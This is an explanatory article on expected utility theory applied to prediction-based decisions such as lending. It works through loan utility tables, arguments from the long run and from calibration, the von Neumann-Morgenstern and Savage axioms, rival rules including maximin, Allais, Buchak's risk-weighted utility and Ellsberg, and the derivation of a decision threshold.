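# Choosing by expected utility when the outcome that matters is unknown

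## What does it mean to decide on something not yet known?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and values. Much of it deals with choice under uncertainty, where an act may turn out well or badly depending on facts the agent does not know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents expected utility theory as the orthodox account of how to choose in such cases. The theory holds that an agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, judged by the agent's own values.

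Banks, courts and hospitals make decisions about people every day without knowing the one fact that would settle the matter. A loan officer has to accept or reject an application before anyone can see whether the borrower repays. A doctor may have to start a treatment before a test can confirm the disease. The institution can still use its records about the person to estimate how likely repayment or disease is, and much of this estimating now relies on statistical models. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, describe these models as already common in lending and hiring, and as spreading through government, from pretrial detention to child maltreatment screening.

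### The elements of the problem

Most decisions of this type share the general structure set out in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025). The *decision-relevant attribute*, written Y, is the fact about the person that would settle the decision if it were known. In the simple case, Y has two values. For a loan, Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and Y = 0 if the applicant would default. The decision, written D, also has two values, D = 1 for acting (lending, treating) and D = 0 for not acting. The *decision maker* is the person or institution that chooses D, and the *decision subject* is the person whom the decision concerns.

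The decision maker cannot observe Y but can observe other things about the person, such as income, employment and past debts. These are the *features*, written x. A statistician or a machine-learning program uses records of earlier cases to work out how often people with given features had Y = 1. The result for a new person is the *predicted probability*, p = P(Y = 1 | x), which reads "the probability that Y equals 1, given the features x". A *decision rule* then maps what the decision maker has observed to a decision. Two examples are "lend whenever p is above 0.8" and "lend to nobody".

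The word "prediction" is slightly misleading here because it suggests the future. In statistics it covers any fact that is unknown when someone acts, as Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) point out in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*. A doctor who can't yet tell whether a patient has a tumour is in the same position as a bank that doesn't know whether a borrower will repay, even though the patient's condition is already a fact.

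Reducing D to two options also leaves out other possible actions. Mitchell and colleagues note that a judge worried about a missed court date could arrange text-message reminders or help with transport, and that a bank could offer a longer loan at a lower rate. Comparing lending with refusing can identify the better of those two options without showing that either is good.

### A loan in four cells

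Suppose that a repaid loan brings the bank 100, a default costs it 400, and a refusal brings 0. With two possible decisions and two possible values of Y, there are four results:

| | Y = 1 (would repay) | Y = 0 (would default) |
|---|---|---|
| **D = 1 (lend)** | 100 | −400 |
| **D = 0 (refuse)** | 0 | 0 |

Each number is a *utility*, a measure of how desirable the result is to the decision maker, and the four together form the *utility table*. In the notation u₁₀, the first subscript is the decision and the second is the outcome, so u₁₀ is the utility when D = 1 and Y = 0. Both entries in the bottom row are zero because the bank earns and loses nothing when it turns an applicant away, whatever the applicant would have done.

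Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, require that u₁₁ > u₀₁ and u₀₀ > u₁₀ in such a table. Under this consistency condition, a bank that knew Y would lend to exactly those who repay. The loan table meets the condition, since 100 > 0 and 0 > −400. A bank that made money even on defaults, perhaps by seizing valuable collateral, would not meet it. That bank would lend to everybody, so it would have no use for a prediction.

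Utility need not be money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that an extra coin is worth less to a person the richer they already are (retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*). For a large bank making small loans, profit is a reasonable measure of utility. In a hospital or a court, somebody has to choose the utilities, and Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2022), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, call that choice "value-laden". They note that organisations often pursue several goals, and that using one number for each combination of decision and outcome drastically simplifies those goals.

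### Expected utility

The bank knows the table but not which column the applicant belongs to. It does have p. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(D = 1) = p × u₁₁ + (1 − p) × u₁₀

EU(D = 0) = p × u₀₁ + (1 − p) × u₀₀

For an applicant with p = 0.85, lending has an expected utility of 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (−400) = 85 − 60 = 25. Refusing has an expected utility of 0, so a bank that follows the rule lends.

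Each loan either brings in 100 or loses 400, so the expected utility of 25 is an average over many such loans. Of 1,000 applicants with p = 0.85, about 850 repay and bring in 85,000, and about 150 default and cost 60,000. The remaining 25,000 comes to 25 per loan. Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, equate rational decision making when Y is unknown with choosing by this average, a substantive claim that needs its own argument.

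The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If a default cost the bank 600 instead of 400, repayment would still be the best result, refusal the middle one and default the worst. But the expected utility of lending at p = 0.85 would fall to 85 − 90 = −5, so the bank should refuse. The unit of measurement does not matter, because multiplying all four utilities by the same positive number does not change which option is better. Adding the same number to each does not change it either.

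### Why a prediction is not yet a decision

That change in the cost of a default also shows how two banks can make the same prediction about the same person and rightly decide differently. If both accept that p is 0.85, a bank that would lose 400 on a default is right to lend, while one that would recover less of its money and lose 600 is right to refuse. Two banks that would lose the same amount can also rightly differ if they have different alternatives. Scantamburlo and colleagues' version of the loan example includes the profit a bank could earn by putting the money into another line of business. If that profit were 30, an expected gain of 25 from lending would not be enough.

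Credit scoring in the United States works much this way. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau describes a credit score as a prediction of how likely a person is to repay on time. FICO, a company that produces such scores, rates a score between 580 and 669 as "fair" and says that many lenders will approve loans at that level, though each lender has its own standards for credit risk.

*First-See-Then-Design*, a 2026 paper on trade-offs between performance and fairness, shows that the best decision depends on the utilities even when the predicted probabilities are perfectly calibrated, meaning that they match actual frequencies. Maximising utility is the same as being right as often as possible only when both kinds of correct decision are worth the same and both kinds of error are equally bad. Lending does not meet these conditions. In the loan table, a bad loan costs 400, while turning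 away a good customer forgoes 100.

For this reason, a yes-or-no prediction is of little use to the bank. A program tuned for accuracy will label an applicant with p = 0.6 "will repay", since repayment is more likely than default. But lending to that applicant has an expected utility of 60 − 160 = −100, so the best available guess about repayment (Y) is a poor guide to whether to lend (D). The bank needs the probability, which it can combine with its own utilities to make the decision. In general, it does this using a cut-off called the threshold, which involves a separate calculation.

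Scantamburlo and colleagues use this distinction to separate two roles. The *prediction modeller* estimates p and aims for predictive performance, while the decision maker chooses D and is responsible for its consequences. The two are often different departments or companies, so the paper lists what each must provide. The decision maker must specify Y, the thing to predict. The modeller must deliver the model, a report of how well it performs and, if the model produces raw scores, a way of converting them into probabilities. One can check predictions against what later happened, but there is no comparable record of "true" decisions, and one can judge a decision only by its purpose and its consequences, including those for other people.

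The law can treat a modeller as a decision-maker. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the lenders who used them made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this scoring on 7 December 2023, in a judgment announced in its *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). According to the National Law Review, the court rejected SCHUFA's view and held that calculating a score already counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Scoring and deciding are still conceptually distinct after the ruling, but how much the distinction matters in practice depends on the lender. If the lender simply follows the score, whoever set the score has in effect settled D as well.

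### The applicant has a utility table too

The utilities so far are the bank's, but the applicant also gains or loses, and by different amounts. In an illustration with a German credit dataset, Hertweck and colleagues assign the applicant +10 for a loan they repay, −5 for a loan they default on, −1 for being refused a loan they could have repaid, and 0 for being refused a loan they would have defaulted on. The −1 reflects the trouble of applying elsewhere, assuming another bank will approve the loan.

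At p = 0.85, both the applicant and the bank prefer the loan. The applicant's expected utility is 8.5 − 0.75 = 7.75 with the loan and −0.85 without it. At p = 0.6, the applicant still prefers the loan, with an expected utility of 6 − 2 = 4 against −0.6 for a refusal, but the bank expects to lose 100 by lending. A bank that maximises its own expected utility refuses the loan without considering the applicant's utilities.

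Adding the two figures cannot settle the conflict, because the bank's 100 is an amount of money and the applicant's 4 is a position on a scale that Hertweck and colleagues chose for the example. More generally, utilities that represent each party's own preferences have no common unit without further assumptions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory. Wilms and Heitz impose the consistency condition only on the decision maker's table. They allow any values in the decision subject's table, since a person may want the loan, or dread the treatment, whatever Y turns out to be.

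The theory does not require a decision maker to be selfish. A bank that cared about its customers could count their losses in the utilities it enters in its four cells. Fairness between social groups is a separate question, because it concerns how gains and losses are distributed across many people.

### Where the uncertainty in p comes from

A predicted repayment probability of 0.85 can describe two different situations. Imagine 100 applicants with identical features. Perhaps each has an 85% chance of keeping a job until the loan is paid off, and who does is a matter of luck. Or perhaps 85 are certain to repay and 15 are certain to default, and the bank can't tell them apart. Wilms and Heitz name both sources of uncertainty, chance in the individual case and the pooling of different people who share the same features. As long as the bank has only those features, it should make the same decision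 in both situations. A further question on the application form might help in the second situation by separating the 85 from the 15, but it couldn't predict luck in the first.

In real cases, an outcome can be unknown both because some of its causes have not happened yet and because others were never recorded. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from a long-running American study of children. Hundreds of researchers had earlier tried to predict the children's outcomes, including school grades at age 15, from 12,942 features recorded up to age 9. The best model for grades scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect prediction. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 and reported 1.75. He was attending an online school, and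 that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. No survey at age 9 could have recorded that. In other families, the interviewers found influences that a survey could have recorded but did not, or had recorded only in coarse categories.

Lundberg and colleagues call the spread of outcomes among people with the same features *irreducible error*, because no better algorithm can remove it while the features and the outcome stay the same. They separate it from *learning error*, the gap between a model's estimate and the true average for people with those features. Learning error can be large. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) trained 59,400 models to diagnose ovarian cancer and applied them to the same 100 patients. Larger training samples made the estimates for each patient more stable, but modelling choices, measurement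 procedures and patient populations still caused large differences, even among models that performed well for the population as a whole.

So the p that a decision maker uses is itself an estimate, and researchers disagree about what it estimates. Scantamburlo and colleagues write of a "true probability" that the modeller should get as close to as possible. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that there are true probabilities to find and holds that different algorithms can suit different goals. Much of the disagreement goes away once the features are fixed. Among all applicants in a given population who have the features x, a definite fraction repays, and a model's estimate can be closer to that fraction or further from it. But no single probability belongs to an individual applicant. Mitchell and colleagues observe that one person's predicted value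 can be higher than another's with one choice of features and lower with a different choice.

### The standard assumptions

The loan calculation assumes that the decision maker knows the four utilities, that these are the same for every person, and that the value of many decisions is the sum of their separate values. It also assumes that the predicted probabilities are reliable, that the decision does not alter Y, and that the decision maker makes many decisions of the same kind, so that the average is what counts.

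Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. Hertweck and colleagues let the loan size s and interest rate z vary between applicants, so the bank's expected utility from lending becomes p × z × s − (1 − p) × s. Each applicant then has a separate utility table, and the reasoning is otherwise unchanged. Differences on the applicants' side are harder to capture. Mitchell and colleagues point out that being refused a loan for an education is likely to affect a life very differently from being refused a similar sum for a holiday home, though both appear as the same refusal. They also note that if a bank turns down one member of a family, another may become less able to repay a loan the bank has already granted, an effect that no table for a single applicant can express.

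## Why choose the option with the highest expected utility?

A bank that lends at p = 0.85 because lending has an expected utility of 25 needs a reason to base its decision on an average, since no single loan will bring in 25. The philosopher Lara Buchak traces the idea, in her *Oxford Handbook* chapter on decision theory, to the letters that Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged in 1654 about how to divide the stakes when a gambling game ends early. Pascal proposed giving each gambler the expected value of their position. A central defence of the rule used to be that it gives good results over many gambles. According to Buchak, that defence has fallen out of favour, and philosophers now argue from axioms, which are simple conditions that any rational preferences should meet. But a lender makes thousands of similar decisions, so it makes sense to begin with the older defence.

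### The long run

Suppose the bank lends to 100 applicants, each with p = 0.85, and that they default independently of one another. The bank's expected total profit is 2,500. It breaks even if 20 borrowers default, since the 80 who repay bring in 8,000 and the 20 defaults cost 8,000. It expects 15 defaults, and the chance of more than 20 is about 7%. With 1,000 such loans, the bank expects 150 defaults and loses money only if there are more than 200, which has a chance below one in 10,000.

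The laws of large numbers extend this pattern to repeated independent trials in general, where the result of one trial does not change the probabilities for the others. Under the weak law, the probability that the average gain per trial lies within any chosen margin of the expected value approaches 1 as the trials continue. Under the strong law, for any margin and any probability below 1, there is a number of trials after which the average stays within the margin from then on, with at least that probability. So if one lending policy has a higher expected utility per loan than another, a bank that follows it for long enough will almost certainly gain more total utility than it would have under the other.

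The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility raises several objections to this argument, including that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, with different options each time. The laws of large numbers partly answer this objection, because some versions allow the trials to differ as long as no single trial is large enough to dominate the total. A person's many small decisions may therefore average out even if no two are alike. The answer fails for the few decisions that matter most, because those do dominate the total.

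A lender has more reason to worry about independence. Suppose all 100 borrowers work at one factory, which has an 85% chance of staying open, and they will all repay if it does and all default if it closes. Each borrower still has p = 0.85, and the expected total is still 2,500. But the bank now either gains 10,000 or loses 40,000, and the chance of a loss is 15% instead of 7%. Lending to more workers at the same factory does not reduce that chance. The bank has calculated its expected utility correctly in both cases, but it has grounds to expect a total near 2,500 only if the borrowers are independent.

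Utilities can depend on one another too. If a bank has capital of 30,000, losing 40,000 is much more than 100 times as bad as losing 400, because it closes the bank. The encyclopedia entry notes that casinos and insurers likewise have to consider their chance of going broke as well as their expected profit.

A coin flip discussed by Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann clearly shows the difference between money and utility. Heads adds 50% to the player's stake and tails takes away 40%, so the expected payoff is 1.05 times the stake. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) explains that this figure is the average over many separate games played in parallel. If a player instead stakes an entire fortune on one flip after another, one head and one tail together multiply the fortune by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 flips with 50 heads, about 0.5% of the fortune is left, although the expected fortune after 100 flips is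 more than 130 times the original.

According to *Sleeping Kelly*, the mistake is to confuse money payoffs with utilities. If each doubling of a fortune adds the same amount of utility, the flip has negative expected utility and the player should decline it. The example is therefore an objection to maximising expected money when gains and losses multiply, but not to maximising expected utility. A bank that makes many small loans from a large reserve is closer to the player with many separate games, for whom the two rules agree.

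The laws of large numbers also give only a high probability of coming out ahead. All 100 independent borrowers could default, though this is extremely unlikely. To get from "this policy will almost certainly come out ahead" to "follow this policy", one has to assume that a nearly certain gain outweighs a very improbable loss. That assumption is already a principle about how to choose under uncertainty, which is what the argument was meant to establish.

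### When the predictions match the count

Benedikt Höltgen reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that chance behaves in any particular way. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, he calls a set of predictions calibrated if they add up to the number of predicted events that happen. Suppose a bank gives 60 applicants a repayment probability of 0.9 and another 40 a probability of 0.8. The predictions add up to 54 + 32 = 86, so they are calibrated on this set if exactly 86 of the 100 applicants repay, no matter which 86.

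Höltgen proves that if predictions are calibrated on every set of cases with the same utility, the sum of the expected utilities equals the total utility that the decision maker actually receives. In symbols, with yᵢ = 1 if event i happens and 0 if it does not, and with uᵢ(1) and uᵢ(0) as the corresponding utilities:

Σ [yᵢ × uᵢ(1) + (1 − yᵢ) × uᵢ(0)] = Σ [pᵢ × uᵢ(1) + (1 − pᵢ) × uᵢ(0)]

If the bank lends to all 100 applicants, the loans form one set, because every repayment brings 100 and every default costs 400. Lending has an expected utility of 50 for each of the 60 applicants with a 0.9 probability of repaying, and 0 for each of the 40 with a 0.8 probability, so the total is 3,000. The bank actually receives the same amount, since 86 applicants repay and 14 default (86 × 100 − 14 × 400 = 3,000).

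The proof works by regrouping a sum. The total utility received is the sum of each possible utility value multiplied by the number of times it occurs. Calibration lets us replace that number with the sum of the predicted probabilities for the cases concerned. Grouping the terms by case instead of by value then gives the sum of the expected utilities. The argument also shows why calibration has to hold within sets of equal utility. If the bank made some loans ten times larger than the rest, too few repayments on the large loans would cost it more than a surplus of repayments on the small ones would bring in.

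Höltgen uses the example of an umbrella to get from this result to a choice between policies. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 0 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry. Leaving it at home has a utility of −3 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. If the forecast probability of rain is p, carrying it has an expected utility of −(1 − p) and leaving it has an expected utility of −3p, so carrying it is better whenever p is above 0.25.

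Suppose that it rains on two of ten days with a forecast of 0.2, and on three of ten days with a forecast of 0.3. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 0.25 gets a utility of −6 over the first group of days and −7 over the second, for a total of −13. Always carrying it and never carrying it each give −15. If it rains on 10% of the days with a forecast of 0.1, on 20% of the days with a forecast of 0.2, and so on, no cut-off gives a higher total than 0.25 does. These totals are the utility the person actually receives, not expected utility.

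This guarantee does not cover every possible policy. Over 20 days there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways of deciding when to carry the umbrella. The best is to carry it only on the five days when it rains, for a total of 0. Höltgen shows that comparing all these policies by their expected utilities would require perfect prediction, with a forecast of 1 for every rainy day and 0 for every dry one. So the result favours expected utility over other ways of acting on the same forecasts, but it cannot show that the decisions were the best in hindsight.

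This argument depends on calibration, as the long-run argument depended on independence, and neither condition holds in the factory example. If either all 100 borrowers repay or none do, predictions of 0.85 each add up to 85, but the number who repay is 100 or 0. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because the predictions aren't calibrated.

A bank also cannot check whether its predictions are calibrated on new loans until it is too late to change the decisions, so it has to infer their calibration from past loans. Höltgen supports this inference by counting possible samples. If a model's average error over a whole population is 0.2, fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 cases would show an average error below 0.05. A good record on a large sample is therefore evidence of good calibration in the population it came from, but much weaker evidence about a new kind of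 borrower.

Höltgen doubts that the argument can support someone who makes only a few grave decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer. He thinks calibration is too much to hope for over so few decisions, and that caution may be more sensible. The argument may therefore support a clinic that treats hundreds of similar cases but not its patient, who faces only one. It also assumes that the decision maker cares about total utility. Someone who wanted above all to avoid getting soaked would carry the umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain was above zero.

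### Axioms for preferences

An argument from axioms applies to single decisions as well as repeated ones. In its best-known version, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 work, every option is a lottery, a list of possible results with their probabilities. Lending at p = 0.85 is a lottery with an 85% chance of repayment and a 15% chance of default. Refusing is a lottery with only one possible result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility gives four axioms for an agent's preferences among lotteries.

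*Completeness* requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. *Continuity* requires that if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is as good as B. *Independence* requires that adding the same third possibility to both options, with the same probability, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the applicant withdraws before the bank's decision takes effect. A bank that prefers lending to refusing should still prefer it, because a withdrawal would have the same result whichever the bank had chosen.

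Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can assign a utility to each result so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine these utilities except for the choice of a unit and a zero point.

The utilities come from continuity. If a repaid loan has a utility of 1 and a default has a utility of 0, we can ask the bank how likely repayment would have to be for it to be indifferent between lending and refusing. If the answer is 0.8, refusing has a utility of 0.8. Multiplying the three utilities by 500 and subtracting 400 gives 100, −400 and 0, the entries in the loan table. In a hospital, where utilities can't be read from accounts, questions like this are one way to find them.

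Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage showed how to derive them from preferences too. In his theory, an act is defined by its result in each possible state of the world. An agent who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows counts as thinking rain more likely than snow. Given Savage's axioms, a full set of preferences among acts determines exactly one probability for every event, together with utilities that are again unique except for the choice of unit and zero point.

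Savage's theorem requires a very large number of imaginary acts. For any given result, there must be an act that produces it in every state, so there must be an act that brings bliss to everyone even if a meteor has wiped out humanity. The theorem gives a meaning to the probabilities of people who have to act without statistical records. It matters less to a bank with a statistical model of repayment, which gets its probabilities from records.

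### From being representable to having a reason

The theorems show that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. To conclude that people ought to maximise expected utility, one must also show that rationality requires the axioms. The usual defence of transitivity, one of those axioms, is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a little to exchange C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and so end up with C again and less money.

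Completeness is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an electrician who has never thought about becoming a singer or an astronaut and has no preference between the two. She is not indifferent either, since an extra $100 for singing would not make her prefer it. A common reply is that rational preferences may have gaps, as long as they can be filled without violating the other axioms. Independence has attracted the most criticism. Its critics include Maurice Allais, Daniel Ellsberg and, on grounds of fairness, Peter Diamond.

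Accepting every axiom does not show that an agent really has the utilities in the theorem. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out that an agent whose preferences fit expected utility can also be described as having beliefs that break the laws of probability and as maximising something other than expected utility. The axioms do not determine which description is true.

Buchak's handbook chapter distinguishes two readings of the instruction to maximise expected utility. On the narrow reading, an agent already has utilities and should maximise their expectation. On the wide reading, which is the only one the axioms support, an agent should have preferences that maximise the expectation of some set of utilities.

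The difference matters when a bank refuses an applicant with p = 0.85. The refusal breaks no axiom, because it is consistent with a table in which a default has utility −600 instead of −400. It is a mistake only if repayment, refusal and default are in fact worth 100, 0 and −400 to the bank. If utilities only summarize preferences, the bank can use the theory to check whether its decisions are consistent with one another, but not to show that a single decision is wrong. If the bank wrote down its utilities in advance, for instance in money, it needs a further reason to care about the average of those numbers. The axioms alone cannot supply that reason, but long-run results and calibration can for a large lender.

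### Rival rules on the same loan

One simple alternative is to act on the likelier outcome, which means lending whenever p is above 0.5. Another is to choose the option with the best worst case, a rule known as maximin. The worst result of lending is −400 and the worst result of refusing is 0, so a bank that follows maximin never lends. The average results per 100 loan applications are as follows:

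| Rule | p = 0.7 | p = 0.85 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest expected utility** | 0 (refuse) | 2,500 (lend) | 9,500 (lend) |
| **Likelier outcome** | −5,000 (lend) | 2,500 (lend) | 9,500 (lend) |
| **Best worst case** | 0 (refuse) | 0 (refuse) | 0 (refuse) |

Acting on the more likely outcome leaves out the cost of a default, as it did for the applicant with p = 0.6. Maximin doesn't use the probabilities, so it leads to the same decision for an applicant who is almost certain to repay as for one who is almost certain to default.

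The Hurwicz criterion takes a weighted average of an option's worst and best results, with a weight α on the best that expresses the decision maker's optimism. For the loan, this average is −400 × (1 − α) + 100 × α, which is above 0 when α is greater than 0.8. A bank lends to everybody if it is that optimistic and to nobody if it is less so, because the rule, like maximin, doesn't use p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents maximin and the Hurwicz criterion as rules for complete ignorance, when the decision maker knows nothing about which state will occur. They are more reasonable in that case than for a bank with records of earlier borrowers, which would have to ignore those records.

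The table compares the rules by their average results, and a defender of maximin could reject that standard. But someone who never risks a loss, however probable the gain, could not cross a road to collect a prize. The more serious rivals to expected utility also use both the probabilities and the utilities, but combine them differently.

### The Allais choices

In 1953, Allais described a pair of choices in which many people's preferences do not fit expected utility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, somebody draws one ticket out of 100, and the prizes are in millions of dollars:

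| Lottery | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **B** | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| **C** | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| **D** | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Many people choose the certain 100 million in A over B. They also choose D over C, because an 11% chance of winning is hardly better than a 10% chance and the prize in D is five times as large. No assignment of utilities is consistent with both choices. Preferring A to B requires that 0.11 × u(100) be greater than 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0), and preferring C to D requires the same inequality.

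The table shows the source of the conflict with independence. A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If we ignore that column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

Savage concluded that the popular preferences are mistaken and that people should revise them once they see the table. Other defenders of expected utility accept the preferences but describe the results more fully. Winning nothing after turning down a certain 100 million involves regret, so the 0 in lottery B is worse than the 0 in lottery D, and the contradiction disappears. But you can make any preferences fit the axioms by adding enough detail to the descriptions, and the axioms would then rule nothing out. John Broome therefore proposed treating two results as different only if the difference justifies preferring one to the other. Regret might pass that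 test for a person who has lost a fortune, but this is less convincing for a bank that makes thousands of small loans.

### Giving more weight to the worse results

Buchak argues, in response to Allais, that the popular preferences are rational and that expected utility theory is too strict. The theory can represent a dislike of risk only through the utilities, by making each further gain worth less than the one before. But people can have different reasons for preferring one cup of coffee to a coin flip between none and two. One person may not want a second cup, while another would enjoy it as much as the first but cares more about being sure of one than about the chance of two. Expected utility theory has to describe both people as valuing the second cup less than the first.

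Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* adds a third ingredient to probability and utility, a risk function r. The calculation starts from the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that much. For a loan, the worst result is −400 and the only improvement is 500, so:

REU(D = 1) = −400 + r(p) × 500

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak often uses r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that are not certain. At p = 0.85, lending is then worth −400 + 0.7225 × 500 = −38.75, and the bank refuses. It would lend only if p were above about 0.894.

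The same function fits the Allais choices. Suppose the utilities of winning nothing, 100 million and 500 million are 0, 1 and 2. Lottery A is worth 1 and lottery B is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so A is better. Lottery C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and lottery D is worth 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, so D is better. With ordinary expected utility and the same utilities, B would be better than A.

Defenders of expected utility reply with a new version of the long-run argument. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused but said he would accept 100 such bets. Samuelson proved that these preferences do not fit expected utility if the colleague would also refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. They do fit Buchak's theory. Thoma (2019) calculates in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that, with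 r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, one bet is worth −$25, any series of three or more is worth accepting, and a series of 100 is worth more than $4,000.

Thoma argues that this apparent success counts against Buchak's theory. Nearly every small risk a person takes is one of a long series. If people judge whole plans and then stick to them, as many critics of expected utility theory recommend, those who follow Buchak's theory will accept almost the same small gambles as people who maximise expected utility. If they judge each gamble alone, they may turn down every one and miss a nearly certain gain from the whole series.

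The loan pools show the limits of this reply. With r(p) = p², a bank that follows Buchak's theory values a pool of 100 independent loans, each with p = 0.85, at about 1,500. It would refuse any one of these loans alone but accept the whole pool, just as Samuelson's colleague would accept the series of bets. The loans to the 100 factory workers are either all repaid or all defaulted on, so the bank values that pool at −40,000 + 0.7225 × 50,000 = −3,875 and refuses it. A bank that maximises expected money values each pool at 2,500 and accepts both.

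In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson proves that the agreement between the theories has limits. If one option has a higher expected value than another, a risk-averse agent of Buchak's type will eventually agree that repeating it is better, but this may take more repetitions than a life contains. The stronger the aversion to risk and the higher the stakes, the more repetitions it takes. If the two options have equal expected value, the agent may keep preferring the safer one however many times the choice is repeated. Wilkinson's examples of decisions that nobody repeats often enough for luck to average out include Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons, so a theory that differs from expected utility only in such cases still differs on the choices that matter most.

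Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, finds that what he considers the strongest argument from axioms against moderate risk aversion depends on an assumption that defenders of such aversion have reason to doubt. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, object that Buchak's model can produce risk-seeking preferences in the Allais choices when applied to full descriptions of the possible results. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, answers other critics and maintains that her theory is rational and does not reduce to expected utility.

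The dispute matters much less for a bank with many small, independent loans. Where loans could fail together, a defender of expected utility can also justify the cautious decision by giving a loss of 40,000 a utility far below −40,000, because such a loss would ruin the bank. The bank then has to assign utilities to the results of whole pools of loans.

### When the probability is itself uncertain

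The loan calculation also assumes that the bank can put a single number on the chance of repayment. In 1961, Ellsberg described a case that challenges that assumption. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

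No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that the probability of black is below 1/3. The second implies that the probability of yellow is below 1/3, so the probability of black must be above 1/3. People seem to prefer bets whose probabilities they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why this might be reasonable with three tennis matches. The bettor knows that the players in the first match are equally good, knows nothing about the players in the second, and knows that one player in the third is much better, but not which one. The bettor could give each player a 0.5 probability of winning in all three matches, yet it seems sensible to bet only on the first.

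Those who accept this reasoning represent uncertain belief with a range of probabilities, known as *imprecise probabilities*. Suppose a bank has few records of similar applicants and can say only that p lies between 0.75 and 0.95. The expected utility of lending then lies between −25 and 75. One rule compares options by their lowest expected utility, so the bank refuses. A less cautious rule takes a weighted average of the lowest expected utility and the expected utility at the bank's best estimate of p. If that estimate is 0.85, the bank lends when the estimate gets more than half the weight. Other rules allow either decision, because lending is better for some probabilities in the range and refusing is better for others.

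Defenders of expected utility reply that the bank should still settle on one probability, since it has to either lend or refuse. If 0.85 is its best estimate, lending has the higher expected utility, and refusing just because the records are thin gives up an expected 25 on each applicant. Critics of rules based on ranges also argue that these rules can lead to inconsistent choices over a series of decisions, though supporters have proposed ways to avoid this. The case for using one probability is strongest when there are many such estimates and their errors are unrelated, so that some are too high and others too low.

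The argument for choosing by expected utility is weaker where a single error could affect the whole group. Höltgen extends his calibration result to ranges, requiring only that the number of events fall between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. If the bank lends to 100 applicants with a range of 0.75 to 0.95, and the range is calibrated in this sense, between 75 and 95 of them will repay, and the bank's total will be between −2,500 and 7,500. A bank that could not survive a loss of 2,500 has a reason to refuse some of these loans, and it could not have learned this from the single estimate of 0.85.

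## How does a predicted probability become a decision?

Once a bank has settled on one estimate of an applicant's p, it can decide whether to lend by comparing p with a single cut-off, the *threshold*. The utility table determines this threshold, so the bank doesn't have to calculate the expected utility of lending and of refusing for every applicant.

### From four utilities to one number

To find the threshold, subtract the expected utility of not acting from that of acting, and group the terms by outcome:

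EU(D = 1) − EU(D = 0) = p × (u₁₁ − u₀₁) − (1 − p) × (u₀₀ − u₁₀)

The first bracket is what the decision maker gains by acting when Y = 1. Call it B, for benefit. The second is what the decision maker loses by acting when Y = 0. Call it C, for cost. In the loan table, B = 100 − 0 = 100 and C = 0 − (−400) = 400. Acting is the better option when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, and dividing by B + C gives

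p > t, where t = C / (C + B)

For the loan, t = 400/500 = 0.8. One default cancels the profit on four repaid loans, so lending and refusing are equally good when the probability of repayment is exactly 0.8. The consistency condition that Wilms and Heitz impose makes B and C both positive, so t lies strictly between 0 and 1.

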